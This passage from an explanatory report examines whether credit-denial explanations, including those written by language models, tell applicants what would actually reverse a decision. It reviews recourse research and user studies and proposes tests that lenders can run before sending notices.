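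People also have to be able to change one factor without disturbing the others. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises his income but resets his length of employment to zero, so he may still be rejected. If he stays in his job until he gets a raise, both factors improve, and he may be approved with a smaller raise than the explanation called for. He can't learn that changing jobs might hurt his application from an explanation that mentions only income.

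When several components contribute to a decision, one action by the applicant can have effects that don't show up when any one component is tested alone. A new job might satisfy the underwriter, but if the applicant's payslip and bank deposits came from different employers, a checking agent could treat the mismatch as a sign of forgery. If she moved house for the job, her new address might raise her fraud score. A lender that tested only the underwriter would find that a higher income leads to approval and would miss both problems.

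The last assumption is that the model will stay the same while the person makes the change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists this among the usual assumptions of recourse methods. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and a pipeline has more parts that can change than a single model does. If each of five components had an independent 10% chance of a relevant change within six months, the chance of at least one changing would be 41%. For example, a supplier could replace its language model without asking the lender.

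According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. The lender could write, "If you apply by September 30 with a verified income of at least $2,800 a month, and nothing else in your file has changed, we will approve this loan." It would have to keep this promise even if it had since replaced the underwriter. The deadline limits the lender's risk, and the applicant can see from the final condition that other changes matter.

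Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power lenders gain by choosing what to reveal. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for the high-interest loan that earns it the most, without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheaper loan. Offering many options, or an interactive tool, would help applicants choose for themselves but might reveal enough for an outsider to reconstruct the model. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

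### Factors that can't change the outcome

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often changing the usual factors would help denied applicants. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four factors with the highest SHAP values for each denied applicant. They then tried every feasible change to one factor at a time. For example, the number of late payments could fall, but age could not.

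With a simple statistical model on FICO's home-equity data, 77.3% of the lists contained no factor that could reverse the denial by itself. The figures for the other two datasets were 100% and 46.8%. Removing factors that nobody can change, such as age, lowered the three figures to 70.3%, 65.1% and 33.1%. Part of the reason is that many denials can't be reversed by changing one factor. In the home-equity data, 41.0% of denied applicants could have been approved by changing one factor and 36.8% only by changing several, while 22.2% had no way to be approved.

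Sometimes the obvious change would not have helped. In a test with a more flexible model, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would have had to earn at least 581 less to reverse the denial by changing income alone. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a lender would ever use a model with such a pattern, and a monotone model rules it out. But an applicant given only the reason code "income" would not learn from it that their income had to be lower.

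Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to a factor that would lead to approval. In their example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. She would be approved with two loans or none but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that factor scores 1, while her age scores 0.

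They would list only factors that score above zero and give no explanation to anyone without such factors. A US lender can't do that, because it owes everyone the principal reasons, including those the person can't change. Barocas and colleagues add that a list of changeable factors could conceal that an unchangeable one, such as race, largely decided the case. The lender can avoid this by giving the true reasons first and then marking which, if any, the applicant could act on.

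### Right reasons, wrong advice

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied the same failure in explanations that language models write about decisions made by fixed rules. Arunkumar V turned seven sets of published rules into software. Three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to computer systems. From each set, Arunkumar V randomly drew 60 invented denials (420 in total), half with one ground and half with several. Because the rules are exact, the software could work out every ground for a denial and every change that would reverse it.

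Twenty language models received the rules, the facts and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences explaining the denial. Eleven were small open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, and four were mid-sized open models. The other five were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5). An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not what the person had asked for, could reverse the decision.

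In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets of more than $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to disqualify them. Gemma-4-12B correctly wrote that their assets exceeded the limit but didn't mention the home. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been denied again.

On the denials with several grounds, the small models passed between 23% and 70% of the time, the mid-sized ones between 44% and 97%, and the five commercial models between 92% and 99%. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% failed, and the number of grounds had a large effect on the results.

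| Grounds for denial | Small open models | Same models, asked to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning turned on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When there were four or more grounds, the person had to change 4.5 facts on average to succeed. That is more than the four reasons the CFPB considers useful, so a short notice may not be able to list everything the person has to fix. Arunkumar V recommends that the notice at least mention that more than one reason applies.

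Checking whether the reasons were correct didn't reveal the problem. When GPT-6 Luna rated explanations for correctness, it ranked one that passed above one that failed only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When Arunkumar V instead asked it whether acting on the explanation would work, the figure rose to 97%. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, reached only 67% on the same question. A compliance team that uses a language model to review notices should therefore ask it whether acting on the explanation would work, and first test it on cases with known answers.

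Asking three of the small models to state exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped much more, and giving the same three models a complete list of grounds from the software brought their average to 95%.

Even these figures overstate how often the explanations help, because an explanation could pass without suggesting a change that works. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of cases. Another language model extracted the advice, and nobody checked that step by hand.

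The denials were random combinations of facts, so the rates don't describe real applicants. But the invented applicant's case has the same structure. Her income looks too low and her fraud score is 0.93, so a notice that gave only one of those grounds would fail her too. The lender's position is harder than Arunkumar V's in one respect, because no software can list every ground on which a language-model underwriter might object.

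### What people can use

Researchers have seldom tested explanations on the people who would receive them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review that found only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included a test with users, and 7% used such a test to compare methods.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared counterfactuals with reason codes. About 100 participants played career counselors for fictional students who had failed to get an internship. They read a student's rejection letter, then chose courses to improve the student's skills before a second application. The letter gave either a counterfactual, which was one set of skill levels that would have succeeded, or reason codes, which were a ranked list of the three most important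 skills. The students also needed the job quickly, but the system that wrote the letters didn't take this into account.

Participants succeeded about equally often with either kind of letter, in 78.5% of cases with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. But when the timetable made the counterfactual's courses slow to complete, participants who followed it needed 2.90 semesters on average, compared with 2.47 for those given reason codes. Most of those given a counterfactual had simply followed it. Even so, 74% of participants preferred counterfactuals, because they liked the exact numbers. In a later experiment, participants offered two counterfactuals succeeded more often than those given reason codes, but still took longer when the timetable was unfavorable.

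The reason codes in this study were better than those in most credit notices because they were listed in order of importance and participants could safely assume that more of any skill would help. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" can't make a similar assumption. The results still support giving both the reason and the target, since a person who knows only the target may not see other ways to reach it.

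Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Let's Get You Hired*, interviewed 20 job seekers who had tried a chatbot that scored their résumés against a job description and suggested improvements. The chatbot had three agents. One played a critical recruiter, another played a supportive mentor, and a moderator combined their views. The job seekers' median rating of how well they could act on the feedback was 34% higher for the chatbot than for their past experience of hiring.

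Sixteen participants valued seeing how their résumés matched the job's requirements, including which gaps were serious. Thirteen liked having both views, and nine of them found the recruiter's criticism more useful. Five wanted advice that considered their personal lives. The chatbot had advised one to get a PhD, which he ruled out because he had a family to support. Another wanted to know whether lacking a skill they couldn't acquire had ended their chances, which is a good reason to tell people when no change would help.

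This is evidence only about what people like, because participants compared the chatbot with their memories of real rejections and nobody checked whether its suggestions led to jobs. However, one story from the study's preparatory interviews is similar to the misread payslip. An engineer received three rejections for a manager role before learning from the hiring manager that a recruiter had wrongly assumed the engineer lacked experience managing people. The engineer could have corrected this assumption after the first rejection if they had known about it.

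### Tests to run before sending notices

A lender can run four tests on past files before it starts sending notices, and again whenever a component changes. The first three are also worth running on individual denials when the lender has the resources for the reruns.

To test a notice, the lender asks someone who has seen only the notice and the applicant's documents to write down what they would do next. The lender makes that change in a copy of the file, updating every document that mentions the fact, and reruns the whole pipeline about 20 times. If the denials continue, the notice fails, usually because it omits another ground, which the lender should find and add. If the change satisfies one component but creates a problem for another, as a new job might, an employee should decide the case. If no realistic change works, the lender should say so in the notice.

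Next, an employee rereads the figure for the named factor from the original document and gives it to the deciding component, with everything else fixed. If the figure changes from $2,300 to $3,200 and the denial becomes an approval, the decision was wrong, and the lender should approve the loan instead of improving the notice. If the figure was right, the employee raises it to the required level and runs the component again. If the loan is still denied, the named factor wasn't enough to explain the outcome, and the lender has to look for another reason.

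If the lender finds misreadings in more than a few files out of a hundred, it should change the pipeline. The simplest fix is to show each applicant the figure the intake agent extracted and ask her to confirm it before any component uses it.

The third test is to run the same case 20 times without changing anything and compare both the decisions and the reason codes. If some runs end in approval, the original denial was partly luck, and an employee should decide from the original documents. If every run ends in denial, but the reason is income in 11 runs and debts in 9, then either each ground is sufficient for denial, which the lender can check by correcting each in turn, or the underwriter is attaching reasons almost arbitrarily. If the reasons are almost arbitrary, the lender should replace the underwriter's judgment on income and debts with fixed rules, rather than just send the more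 common reason.

Shuffling the order of the lending rules in the underwriter's instructions is also worthwhile. In a separate experiment by Arunkumar V, reversing their order never changed a decision, but it raised the pass rate of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations from 32% to 65%.

Finally, the lender can test the process with denials whose cause it already knows. It takes files that the pipeline approves every time, changes one thing in each that produces a denial, and runs the whole process through to the finished notice. It might raise a fraud score to 0.93 or swap two digits in the recorded income. The process fails if the notice gives a different reason or a catch-all. For the swapped digits, it also fails if the notice omits the recorded income, which would let the applicant spot the mistake. Some files should contain two planted causes, to check that the notice includes both.

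If a test plants 100 causes and the notices miss none, the true failure rate could still be up to 3%, and planted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones. If the notices reliably report causes that act through fixed rules but miss those that act through the underwriter, the lender should stop letting the underwriter decide. An agent could still read the payslip, the applicant could confirm the figure, and a fixed rule could compare it with $2,800.
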